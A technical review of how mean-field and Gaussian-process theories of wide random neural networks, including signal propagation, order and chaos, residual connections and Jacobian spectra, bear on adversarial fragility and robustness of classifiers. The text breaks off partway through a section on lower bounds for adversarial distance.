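# What mean-field theories of deep networks predict about adversarial fragility and robustness

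## Background on wide random networks and adversarial examples

Mean-field theory of deep networks uses mathematics and statistical physics to study very wide neural networks with random weights. It describes a network by a few averages over its neurons instead of by its individual weights. Researchers can use these averages to calculate whether two similar inputs become more or less alike as they pass through the network. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change a network's answer. Both subjects concern sensitivity, which is how much a network's output changes when its input changes slightly.

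A feed-forward network turns an input x, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, into an output by way of L layers of N neurons each. Every neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and applies a fixed function φ, the activation function, to the total. Writing h_l for the list of totals in layer l, W_l for its weights and b_l for its biases:

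h_1 = W_1 x + b_1

h_l = W_l φ(h_(l−1)) + b_l, for l = 2, …, L

The last layer has the same form but no activation function, and it produces the output f(x). Papers in this literature often use the activation functions ReLU, which is max(0, u), and tanh, which is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. A network that chooses between two classes needs only one output, and the sign of f(x) determines the class. With more classes, the network has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output, so the difference between two outputs plays the role of f.

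Training starts from random weights. Each weight is usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N (σ_w²/d in the first layer), and each bias from one with variance σ_b². Each neuron sums N weighted inputs, and dividing the variance by N keeps the total at the same order of magnitude however wide the layer is, as Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) explain in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. A network that has been initialized this way but not yet trained is called a random network.

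### Why a wide random network is a Gaussian process

In a network with one hidden layer, the total input to each hidden neuron is exactly Gaussian at any width, because it is a sum of fixed pixel values multiplied by Gaussian weights. The values are no longer Gaussian after the activation function; ReLU, for example, sets every negative total to zero. But the network's output is again a sum, over N hidden neurons whose contributions are independent and identically distributed, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian as N grows. The argument goes back to Neal in the 1990s; *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) gives a compact modern version.

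The same reasoning applies to several inputs at once. If ten images pass through one random network, their ten outputs are jointly Gaussian in the infinite-width limit. A random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is called a Gaussian process. This one has mean zero, so its kernel K(x, x′), the average of f(x)f(x′) over all draws of the weights, determines it completely.

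Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, carried the argument through deeper networks one layer at a time. The kernel of the first layer's totals is

K_1(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x′)/d

and each further layer follows from the one before:

K_(l+1)(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(u′)]

where u and u′ are Gaussian variables whose variances and covariance come from K_l. Only three numbers pass from layer to layer for any pair of inputs: the variance at x, the variance at x′ and the covariance between them.

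Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one at a time, so that each layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs. This leaves a gap in the derivation, because in a real network all the layers are finite at once, and the neurons in the second layer are not independent when they share the same first-layer outputs. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the Gaussian limit holds when all the layers grow together, for Gaussian weights and any activation function that grows no faster than linearly, including ReLU and tanh.

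The proof in Hanin (2021), *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, also shows why the dependence between neurons in a layer disappears. Given the previous layer, the neurons in the next layer are independent sums, each close to Gaussian. They share a variance that depends on the previous layer only through an average over its N neurons. Those neurons are correlated, but weakly enough for the law of large numbers to apply, so the average converges to a fixed value as N grows and the shared randomness vanishes. The theorem holds at any fixed depth and for any weight distribution with mean zero and finite moments, provided the biases are Gaussian.

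Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that at a single input the gap between the network's distribution and the Gaussian one shrinks like 1/N, where N is the width, and that no faster rate is possible. For several inputs jointly, their bound is 1/√N, which they suspect is pessimistic. Their results also cover the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input, which govern its sensitivity.

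A deeper network must also be wider to stay close to the infinite-width limit. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (2026) cites calculations in which the ratio of depth to width, L/N, controls the departures from this limit. The proven guarantees for depth are much weaker. In *Wide neural networks with general weights*, Celli (2026) established the limit for general weight distributions when depth grows no faster than the cube root of log₂ N, which rises only from about 2.2 to 2.7 as N goes from a thousand to a million. Celli does not regard this condition as sharp, and obtains errors of order L/N in special cases, including a ReLU network with Gaussian weights at a single input.

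The limit also holds beyond plain feed-forward networks. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, proved an error bound of order 1/√N for a broad class of architectures that reuse weights, including recurrent networks and, in a restricted form, transformer attention layers.

### Two theories called "mean-field"

Physicists derived the same recursion by assuming what the theorems above prove. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) describes the mean-field approximation as replacing each neuron's total with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Lee and colleagues observe that their kernel recursion is exactly the one from this mean-field work, so the mean-field and Gaussian process descriptions are the same theory. It can be accurate at practical widths. Poole and colleagues simulated individual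 tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer and found that they closely matched the predicted averages.

Unfortunately the name also belongs to something else. In the other theory the output of a two-layer network is a plain average over its neurons, (1/N) Σ σ(x; θ_i), where θ_i stands for all the weights of neuron i; *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2019) uses this form. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) explains the label: the neurons resemble particles that interact only through the function they jointly compute. The object of study is ρ, the distribution of the weights across neurons, and how it moves during training. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) gives the equation, which up to a constant factor is

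∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ)

Each neuron slides downhill on a landscape Ψ, and Ψ itself depends on the error that the whole network still makes.

When the output is an average over N neurons and the weights are independent with mean zero, it shrinks like 1/√N, so a wide untrained network has an output close to zero and there is no Gaussian process left to analyse. But this scaling lets the hidden layer change substantially during training. Favaro and colleagues use "mean-field limit" in this second sense, as one route to studying feature learning. From here on, "mean-field limit" without qualification refers to the random-network theory.

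### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, define an adversarial perturbation of x as a vector δ, much shorter than x, for which f(x) and f(x + δ) have opposite signs. They credit Szegedy and colleagues with finding such perturbations in 2014, and Goodfellow and colleagues with proposing soon afterwards that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. The adversarial distance of x is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the decision. It measures how close x is to the decision boundary, the set of points where f is zero. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, point out that this definition does not depend on the true label.

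The length of a vector can be measured in several ways. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the ℓ2 norm, written ‖x‖ below, is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is its largest absolute entry. Adding 0.01 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image produces a change with ℓ∞ norm 0.01, ℓ2 norm 0.55 and ℓ1 norm 31. Changing only one number by 0.55 gives the same ℓ2 norm, but the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are then both 0.55.

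De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, note that for an input of dimension d with entries of order one, the ℓ1 norm grows like d, the ℓ2 norm grows like √d, and the ℓ∞ norm does not grow. Adversarial distances are therefore hard to compare across norms or image sizes. Relative distances, which are divided by the norm of the input, are easier to compare.

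### The linear baseline

The simplest random network has no hidden layer. It computes f(x) = w·x, where w is a random Gaussian vector. Its decision boundary is the flat surface where w·x = 0, and one can calculate the adversarial distance exactly.

A perturbation r reaches the boundary when w·(x + r) = 0, that is, when w·r = −w·x. Since |w·r| can never exceed ‖w‖‖r‖, r must be at least |w·x|/‖w‖ long. A perturbation parallel to w attains this minimum:

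r = −(w·x) w/‖w‖²

*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, gives this formula and credits Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with the attack that builds on it. Their method, *DeepFool* (2015), projects the input onto the nearest flat boundary. If the boundary is curved, it treats the classifier as linear near the current point and repeats the projection. The resulting perturbation may not be the shortest. The shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) reports that DeepFool's perturbations do not always do so. A successful attack therefore gives an upper bound on the adversarial distance, which a better attack may lower.

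Now let w be random. If its entries have variance σ_w²/d, then w·x is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_w‖x‖/√d, while ‖w‖ is very close to σ_w. The weight variance cancels, and the distance is

|w·x|/‖w‖ ≈ |Z| ‖x‖/√d

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. The typical relative distance is 1/√d. For an image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, d is 3,072 and this comes to 1.8% of the input's length. For 224 by 224 pixels d is 150,528 and it comes to 0.26%. These are typical values with a wide spread around them: at d = 3,072 the median is 1.2%, and in one draw of the weights out of twenty the boundary lies within about 0.11%.

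The relative distance is still of order 1/√d under the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms, apart from a logarithmic factor for ℓ1. The best ℓ∞ attack moves every entry by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The best ℓ1 attack puts the entire change on the entry with the largest weight.

So even an untrained, single-layer linear classifier has adversarial examples, and high dimension alone accounts for them. Any claim that depth or initial weights make a random network fragile must be compared with this figure. This comparison is fair because Bubeck and colleagues proved that wide random two-layer networks are close to linear over distances of this size.

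### Random and chosen perturbations

The attack works because it points along w. A random unit vector in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d along any given direction, so a random perturbation of the same length as the attack changes the output about √d times less. This factor is about 55 at d = 3,072 and 388 at d = 150,528. Along a random line, the boundary is typically about ‖x‖ away, which is the input's distance from zero. A classifier can therefore be almost immune to random noise and still fail under a tiny, deliberately chosen perturbation.

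*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies the cases between random and adversarial perturbations, where the attacker can choose any perturbation within the span of m random directions. For linear classifiers, it proves that the shortest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times the adversarial distance, with high probability. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the directions therefore needs a perturbation ten times longer than the optimum, which is 2.6% of the input's length on the random baseline at d = 150,528. The relation also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the curvature of the decision boundary is small enough.

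### What a prediction has to specify

Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a theorem about networks whose weights barely move in training may explain why training converges without explaining feature learning, and that a robustness guarantee may rest on one specific model of the attacker. The scope of a mean-field prediction about adversarial examples similarly depends on which networks it covers, whether the perturbations are random or chosen, and whether it holds before or after training.

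Whether a result applies to a given network depends mainly on the network's width, depth and initial weights. A result for infinite width at fixed depth may be a poor guide to a network in which L/N is not small. The kind of perturbation also matters and is easier to overlook. For example, Poole and colleagues found a transition between order and chaos in random networks, but they identified it by the average growth of a random perturbation. That average alone does not determine the effect of the worst perturbation, and in the linear case the two differ by a factor of √d.

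Training is the hardest of the three. Hanin gives two reasons to expect that we can learn about trained networks from random ones. The first is heuristic. Random matrices match the spectra of heavy atoms surprisingly well, and coarse properties of trained networks might likewise resemble those of random ones. The second is a set of theorems for very wide networks, in which no single weight has to move far to fit the data. Favaro and colleagues answer that this regime comes "at a steep explanatory cost", because networks used in practice do learn features from their data.

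Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard constructed a task in which each image contains a single vertical or horizontal line, and every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in one class and darker by a in the other. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by overall brightness, with an adversarial distance of √d·a for images of d pixels. No linear classifier with perfect accuracy has a larger average distance. As a shrinks, the distance approaches zero while the accuracy stays perfect. This distance depends on how the two classes differ, which a calculation about random weights leaves out.

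## How layers stretch or shrink small differences

Poole and colleagues split the kernel recursion into one map for the size of a signal and another for the similarity between two signals. The slope of the similarity map at the point where the signals are identical determines whether two nearly identical inputs move apart or closer together as they pass through a random network.

### The length map

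Take one input and let q_l be the average of h² over the N neurons of layer l. The literature calls q_l the length of the signal, although strictly it is a squared length per neuron. Neuron i of the next layer receives the total Σ_j W_ij φ(h_j) + b_i. Its weights are independent with mean zero, so products of different weights average to zero and the variance of the total is

σ_w² · (1/N) Σ_j φ(h_j)² + σ_b²

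In a wide layer the values h_j follow a Gaussian distribution with variance q_l. The average over neurons is then almost equal to an expectation over a single standard Gaussian variable z, which gives the length map:

q_(l+1) = σ_w² E[φ(√q_l z)²] + σ_b²

The map starts from q_1 = σ_w²‖x‖²/d + σ_b². A fixed point is a value q* that the map leaves unchanged, and it is stable if nearby values move towards it.

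For tanh without biases, the fixed points depend on whether σ_w² exceeds 1. Below 1, the only fixed point is zero, and every signal shrinks to zero with depth. Above 1, zero becomes unstable and a positive fixed point appears, so small signals grow and large ones shrink toward it. Biases add variance in every layer, so with any bias there is exactly one fixed point, which is positive and stable.

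Poole and colleagues checked this on tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, a bias standard deviation of 0.3 and several weight variances. Signals of different initial lengths typically settled at q* within about four layers. After the first few layers of a deep tanh network, the signal's length therefore barely depends on the input's length and can be treated as constant.

### The correlation map and the stretch factor

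Now take two inputs whose lengths have both settled at q*, and let c_l be the correlation between their totals in layer l. The covariance line of the kernel recursion, divided by q*, becomes the correlation map:

c_(l+1) = (σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(u′)] + σ_b²) / q*

Here u = √q* z_1 and u′ = √q* (c_l z_1 + √(1 − c_l²) z_2), where z_1 and z_2 are independent standard Gaussian variables. If c_l is 1, then u and u′ are the same and the numerator is the length map at its fixed point, so the correlation between two identical inputs stays at 1.

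For two inputs that are nearly identical, it is easiest to follow their difference. The mean squared difference between the two totals is 2q*(1 − c_l). In the next layer the biases cancel, because both inputs pass through the same network, and what remains has mean square σ_w² E[(φ(u) − φ(u′))²]. When u′ is close to u, φ(u) − φ(u′) is approximately φ′(u)(u − u′). The difference u − u′ is also almost uncorrelated with u, so the expectation splits into two factors:

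2q*(1 − c_(l+1)) ≈ σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²] · 2q*(1 − c_l)

The multiplier is the stretch factor:

χ1 = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

The factor by which a layer multiplies a small squared difference is also the slope of the correlation map at c = 1. The weights multiply the squared difference by σ_w², and the activation function multiplies it by its squared slope, averaged over the neurons. Neurons on the flat ends of tanh have slopes near zero, so they pass on almost none of the difference.

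Small departures of χ1 from 1 compound over many layers. At χ1 = 1.1, the squared difference grows 117-fold over 50 layers, and the difference itself grows about 11-fold. At χ1 = 0.9, the difference shrinks to 7% of its initial size over the same depth.

### Order and chaos in tanh networks

When χ1 is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and any two inputs become more alike until their correlation reaches 1. When χ1 exceeds 1, nearby inputs separate, and their correlation settles at some value c* below 1. If the weight variance rises while the bias variance stays fixed, c* remains at 1 until χ1 passes 1. It then begins to fall, because the weights and the nonlinearity lower the correlation between inputs while the shared biases raise it. At large weight variance, the biases hardly matter and c* approaches zero, so all inputs end up nearly orthogonal.

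The edge of chaos is the curve χ1 = 1 between the two phases. Each point on it has its own fixed length q*, and Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, writes the curve in terms of that length:

σ_w² = 1 / E[φ′(√q* z)²]

σ_b² = q* − σ_w² E[φ(√q* z)²]

The second equation is the length map at its fixed point, solved for the bias variance. For tanh, the curve starts at σ_w² = 1 with no bias, where q* is zero and the network is effectively linear. It passes close to σ_w² = 2 at a bias variance of 0.104. The weight variance rises with the bias variance along the curve because larger biases push more neurons onto the flat ends of tanh, so larger weights are needed to keep small differences from shrinking.

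In the simulations of Poole and colleagues, correlations took about 20 layers to approach c*, compared with four for the lengths. The correlation map lies close to the line on which input equals output, so each layer changes the correlation only slightly.

Chaotic networks lose information too. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) states that when a network repeats the same correlation map, every initial correlation strictly between −1 and 1 tends to the same limit as depth grows. In the ordered phase all inputs eventually look the same, and in the chaotic phase all pairs of distinct inputs eventually look equally different. According to *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019), at infinite width and depth an ordered network computes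 a constant function, while a chaotic one computes a function that is discontinuous everywhere. Real networks have finitely many layers, so they show only the beginning of either process.

On the edge itself the first-order change vanishes and a slower one takes over. For smooth activation functions, Caesar gives the next term:

1 − c_(l+1) = (1 − c_l) − κ(1 − c_l)²

The constant κ = ½ σ_w² q* E[φ″(√q* z)²] comes from the curvature of the activation function. After many layers, 1 − c_l is close to 1/(κl), whatever its initial value. So even at the edge of chaos, inputs become more alike with depth, but 1 − c_l shrinks as 1/l instead of exponentially. The correction is quadratic in 1 − c_l, so it affects very similar inputs much less than dissimilar ones.

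### How deep a signal reaches

Schoenholz and colleagues expressed these rates as depth scales, meaning the number of layers over which a deviation from the fixed point falls by a factor of e. In the ordered phase the depth scale for correlations is

ξ_c = −1/ln χ1

This scale is 9.5 layers at χ1 = 0.9 and about 100 at χ1 = 0.99, and it diverges at the edge of chaos. In the chaotic phase the same formula applies, with the slope of the correlation map at c* in place of χ1. A second scale, ξ_q, describes how fast the length settles. Its slope is χ1 + σ_w² E[φ″φ], evaluated at the fixed point. For tanh the extra term is always negative, so the length settles quickly even where the correlation does not settle at all.

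The squared gradient of the training loss is also multiplied by χ1 at each layer as it travels back from the output, so it vanishes in the ordered phase and explodes in the chaotic phase. To derive this, Schoenholz and colleagues had to assume that the backward pass uses random weights independent of those in the forward pass. In fact both passes use the same weights, but in their tests on random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, using MNIST images of handwritten digits, gradients still grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates. Caesar has since shown that with Gaussian weights the two passes match exactly at any width. Across many random networks, the squared distance between neighbouring inputs and the squared gradient, taken for a randomly chosen output direction, follow one and the same distribution.

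Their main hypothesis was that a network can be trained only if its depth is not much greater than ξ_c, because gradient descent cannot learn to separate two inputs that have become indistinguishable by the last layer. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers with weight variances from 1 to 4 and a bias variance of 0.05, on MNIST and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Training succeeded up to a depth of about 6ξ_c, and this limit did not obviously depend on the dataset, the optimiser or the length of training. The factor of six is empirical, and they did not explain it. At that depth, a difference in correlation has fallen to e^−6, or 0.25%, of its initial value.

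An experiment with dropout helps to show whether gradient size or ξ_c limits the depth at which networks can be trained. Dropout switches off a random set of neurons during training, a different set each time. Two copies of the same input therefore come out different, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point, the sharp transition disappears and ξ_c stays finite everywhere. One can still choose a weight variance at which gradients neither vanish nor explode, so very deep networks would still train if only gradient size mattered. But dropping as little as 1% of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, and the limit again followed ξ_c. These results come from trained networks, but they concern only whether training gets started. The networks that trained reached 100% accuracy on their training data, and the experiment did not examine how sensitive they were afterwards.

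### ReLU networks and the two senses of chaos

The analysis so far needs a fixed length, and ReLU generally does not provide one. ReLU sets half of a symmetric distribution to zero and leaves the other half unchanged, so E[φ(√q z)²] = q/2 and the length map is a straight line:

q_(l+1) = (σ_w²/2) q_l + σ_b²

The slope of ReLU is 1 for half the neurons and 0 for the rest, so χ1 = σ_w²/2 whatever the length of the signal. Without biases, the signal and any small difference in it are both multiplied by √(σ_w²/2) at each layer. Over 20 layers, both grow 2.6-fold at σ_w² = 2.2 and shrink to 0.35 of their original size at σ_w² = 1.8.

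The angle between two inputs behaves quite differently. Without biases the correlation map has a closed form, which Martens and colleagues take from earlier work on kernels:

c_(l+1) = [√(1 − c_l²) + (π − arccos c_l) c_l] / π

The weight variance does not affect the correlation between two signals. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so larger weights rescale all signals equally and leave the angles between them unchanged. For two orthogonal inputs, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.318, 0.494 and 0.605 over the first three layers, and reaches about 0.87 after ten layers and 0.95 after twenty. Martens and colleagues calculate that 100 layers map every possible correlation, from −1 to 1, into the interval from 0.996 to 1. At a correlation of 0.996, the distance between the two signals is 9% of their length.

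*Chaos* can therefore mean either that absolute differences grow, which requires χ1 > 1, or that angles between nearby inputs grow, which requires the correlation map to have a slope above 1 at c = 1. In a tanh network, the length is constant after the first few layers, so a difference can grow only if the angle grows too, and the two conditions coincide. A ReLU network without biases can meet the first condition but never the second. At σ_w² = 2.2, for example, absolute differences grow exponentially while the angles between inputs still shrink.

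This matters for classification because the decision depends only on the sign of the output. In a ReLU network without biases, raising σ_w² multiplies the output by a positive constant and leaves the decision boundary where it was, so growth in the first sense does not by itself indicate how large the adversarial distance is.

Near c = 1, each layer reduces 1 − c by approximately 0.3(1 − c)^(3/2). Hayou and colleagues proved that 1 − c_l approaches 9π²/(2l²) at large depth, which is faster than the 1/l rate of smooth activation functions at their edge of chaos. But because of the power 3/2, very similar inputs converge much more slowly than different ones. If a perturbation starts at 1.4% of the input's length, close to the typical adversarial distance in the linear baseline for a small colour image, then 1 − c starts at 0.0001. Over 20 layers, the relative size of this perturbation falls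 by only about 3%, while two orthogonal inputs come to within about 19 degrees of each other.

With biases, ReLU networks have an ordered phase. If σ_w² is below 2, the length settles at σ_b²/(1 − σ_w²/2) and correlations approach 1 exponentially. Above 2, the length diverges. Hayou and colleagues find that the edge of chaos is the single point σ_w² = 2 with no bias. He and colleagues recommended this setting in 2015 to keep the size of the signal constant. In plots of random 20-layer networks, the output was almost constant across the input square in the ordered phase and varied much more at the edge of chaos.

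*Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) describes the closing of angles as a degeneration in which a deep random network approaches a constant function, giving nearly the same output for every input. One remedy it cites is a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs instead of zero, with the slope adjusted to the network's depth. Martens and colleagues developed a broader remedy, which shifts and rescales the input and output of each activation function until the correlation map of the whole network is well behaved. Combined with K-FAC, a stronger optimiser than plain gradient descent, this let them train very deep networks on the large image dataset ImageNet without residual connections or normalisation layers. K-FAC alone was not enough to do this. Training was about as fast as for standard residual networks, with slightly lower accuracy on new images. This result is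 stronger evidence than a correlation between ξ_c and trainability, because they changed the map and training improved.

### Residual connections

Most modern deep networks do not pass a signal through one layer after another in the plain way assumed so far. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to the signal it received:

y_l = y_(l−1) + φ(W_l y_(l−1) + b_l)

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, worked out the mean-field recursions for this case. A small difference now reaches the next layer by two routes. The direct route preserves it, and the route through the weights adds a random contribution. The squares of the two contributions add up, so the multiplier per layer is

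1 + σ_w² E[φ′(√q z)²]

This factor is always greater than 1, so gradients in such a network cannot vanish. With tanh, their growth is slower than exponential. Every layer adds at most 1 to the mean square of the signal, which therefore grows in proportion to l. As the signal grows, more neurons sit on the flat ends of tanh, and E[φ′²] falls like 1/√l. Multiplying factors of the form 1 + C/√l gives roughly exp(2C√l), where 2C is about 1.06σ_w. Doubling the logarithm of the growth takes four times the depth, compared with twice the depth in an ordinary chaotic network.

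Correlations also change more slowly. In tanh residual networks they approach their limit as a power of the depth, with an exponent between about 0.36 and 0.5, so a network with a realistic number of layers is still far from the limit. Yang and Schoenholz describe such networks as hovering near the edge of chaos without tuning.

ReLU residual networks are an exception. ReLU does not saturate, so E[φ′²] stays at ½ and the growth does not slow. In the version with a second weight matrix of variance σ_v² after the activation function, lengths, squared distances and squared gradients all grow by a factor of about 1 + σ_v²σ_w²/2 per layer. With σ_w² = 1.69 and σ_v² = 1.5 this factor is 2.27, and the numbers in the simulation overflowed after around 100 layers. The gap between the correlation and 1 shrinks like 1/l², so angles shrink like 1/l. A plain ReLU network with σ_w² above 2 shows the same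 combination of exponentially growing absolute differences and shrinking angles.

When Yang and Schoenholz trained these networks on MNIST, the best initial settings depended on the activation function. For tanh, gradient growth set the limit, and the largest weight variance that still gave the best accuracy was inversely proportional to depth. For ReLU, accuracy was highest at settings just short of numerical overflow, where differences between inputs grew the most. The correlation between inputs did not predict performance in any of their experiments. In plain networks, by contrast, trainable depth followed the correlation depth scale. The experiments also show that networks with high absolute sensitivity at initialisation can reach good accuracy after training. The networks had no convolutions or batch normalisation, so they differed from the residual networks used in practice.

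Multiplying the added term by a small number ρ is a common way to limit the growth. The multiplier per layer is then 1 + ρ²C, where C is the added term's contribution without scaling. If ρ is 1/√L, the product over L layers stays below e^C however deep the network is. Fischer, Dahmen and Helias (2024), in *Field theory for optimal signal propagation in ResNets*, derived the same scaling by calculating how strongly the output statistics of a random network with an S-shaped activation function respond to a change in the input statistics. This response decays exponentially with depth in plain networks and much more slowly in residual networks. In residual networks, it has a single maximum as ρ varies. When ρ is too large the signal saturates, and when it is too small the added layers contribute almost nothing. The ρ that maximizes the response decreases as 1/√L and, for deep networks, lies between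 0.1 and 0.3, the range engineers had already found by trial and error.

### Typical networks and average networks

The recursions describe infinitely wide networks, in which every random draw of the weights gives the same lengths and correlations. At finite width the average over N neurons fluctuates from layer to layer by a relative amount of order 1/√N. Caesar treats the logarithm of the squared distance between two nearby inputs as a random walk, to which each layer adds a random step. The mean step is

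ln χ1 + a_1/N

where a_1 is a negative number that depends on the activation function. It is −2.5 for ReLU, and −1.68 for tanh on the edge of chaos at a bias variance of 0.05.

The correction is negative because growth factors multiply. Suppose each layer multiplied the squared distance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average squared distance over many networks would stay the same from layer to layer, because a few networks with many factors of 1.5 would offset the shrinkage in the others. But a typical network, which is what someone who trains only one will most likely get, would lose a quarter of the squared distance every two layers.

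Whether this matters depends on L/N. In a tanh network of 20 layers with 1,000 neurons each, the typical squared distance is only about 3% below the infinite-width value, which fits the close agreement Poole and colleagues observed. In a network of 96 layers with 64 neurons each, the median squared gradient at χ1 = 1 falls to 8% of its value at the output. Individual networks also differ widely. By Caesar's variance estimate for this case, one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 11 in the squared distance.

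To keep the typical distance constant, a tanh network at this bias variance needs a weight variance larger by about 7.9/N. At N = 64 this is 0.12, and simulations gave 0.14. Earlier calculations found no shift in the edge of chaos at this order, but earlier simulations found one. Caesar attributes the disagreement to the difference between average and typical networks. At width 64, an initialisation rule based on the shift gave higher accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than the standard rules at their usual settings, and the advantage was large in deep networks.

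### The most stretched direction

The stretch factor χ1 also averages over random perturbations, but an attacker does not choose perturbations at random. A single layer changes a small perturbation u of its input into J u, where J is the layer's matrix of derivatives, and χ1 is the average of ‖J u‖²/‖u‖² over random u and random weights.

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest one is the greatest stretching that any perturbation can undergo. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the whole distribution of singular values for the input Jacobian of a wide random network, taking the input, hidden and output layers to have the same width. The mean squared singular value is χ1^L, so at the edge of chaos it is 1 at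 any depth. The largest squared singular value, for deep ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, is

s_max² ≈ χ1^L · 2eL

where e is the base of natural logarithms. With χ1 = 1 and 20 layers this is 109, so one particular perturbation grows about tenfold while a random one keeps its length on average. At 100 layers the most stretched perturbation grows about 23-fold. Even a single Gaussian layer without an activation function already doubles the length of one direction when χ1 = 1. Many other directions shrink to compensate, and as depth increases the singular values pile up near zero and develop a long upper tail. Simulated networks of width 1,000 matched the calculated distributions closely.

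When a classifier has a single output, its Jacobian has only one row, the gradient of f, so its only nonzero singular value is the gradient's length. Once the lengths have settled, the mean square of that value is σ_w² χ1^(L−1), so in this case χ1 determines the size of the worst effect. A random perturbation produces only about 1/√d of that effect, as in the linear baseline. The additional growth of s_max appears when the output has many components and the attacker can choose which of them to move.

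A network approximately preserves the length of small differences in every direction when all the singular values of its Jacobian are close to 1, a condition Pennington and colleagues call dynamical isometry. In a deep linear network with orthogonal weight matrices, which only rotate or reflect their inputs, every singular value is exactly 1. Deep networks with Gaussian weights never satisfy the condition. ReLU networks cannot satisfy it either, even with orthogonal weights, because about half their neurons have slope zero whatever the weight variance is.

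S-shaped activation functions leave more room. Pennington and colleagues did the calculation for hard tanh, which is a straight line between −1 and 1 and flat outside. Let p be the fraction of neurons on the straight part. With orthogonal weights at the edge of chaos, the largest squared singular value of a deep network is approximately

s_max² ≈ ((1 − p)/p) · eL

Moving along the edge towards σ_w² = 1 makes q* smaller and brings p closer to 1. If p is about 1 − 1/L, the largest singular value stays near 1.6 at any depth, but the network is then almost linear at initialisation.

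They then trained networks of 200 layers and 400 neurons per layer on CIFAR-10. They compared tanh at σ_w² = 1.05, tanh at σ_w² = 2 and ReLU at σ_w² = 2, choosing the biases so that χ1 was 1 in every case. The tanh network closest to isometry learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU network with all four optimisers they tried, so χ1 alone does not determine training speed.

They also tracked the singular values during training. Networks that started close to isometry stayed that way for a while and then drifted away from it. The best starting point was a small but nonzero q* rather than perfect isometry. It preserved isometry better later in training and gave the fastest learning and the highest test accuracy.

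## How far the nearest adversarial example lies in a random network

Whether a small change of the input flips the decision depends on how strongly the network stretches the change and on how far the output was from zero to begin with. As long as the gradient stays roughly constant, the adversarial distance is the ratio of the two:

adversarial distance ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

This is exact for the linear baseline and gives a typical relative distance of 1/√d. Theorems published since 2020 establish the same order of magnitude for random networks with hidden layers. Some show that the decision boundary is rarely closer than this, and others show that an attacker can reach it at about this distance.

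### A lower bound from the Gaussian process

De Palma and colleagues proved the lower bound for infinitely wide random ReLU networks. These networks can combine fully connected layers, residual connections, convolutional layers and pooling. Convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image, and pooling merges neighbouring positions. Since such a random network is a Gaussian process, they first proved a theorem about Gaussian processes and then showed that the networks satisfy its conditions.

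Let D(x, y) be the root-mean-square difference between the outputs at x and y, averaged over draws of the weights:

D(x, y)² = K(x, x) − 2K(x, y) + K(y, y)

The theorem requires constants C and M for which

√K(x, x) ≥ C‖x‖ and D(x, y) ≤ M C‖x − y‖

The first condition keeps the typical output from being too small, and the second limits how fast outputs can move apart. Together they mean that a relative change of the input causes a typical relative change of the output at most M times as large. Under these conditions, the probability that a boundary passes within an ℓ1 distance r of x is at most p whenever

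r ≤ p√π ‖x‖ / (M (12√(ln 4d) + 8 ln d √(ln 2d) + 2√π))

Apart from the logarithms, the right-hand side is a fixed fraction of the Euclidean length ‖x‖. The ℓ1 norm of a typical image is about √d times its Euclidean length, so the relative ℓ1 distance is at least of order 1/√d.

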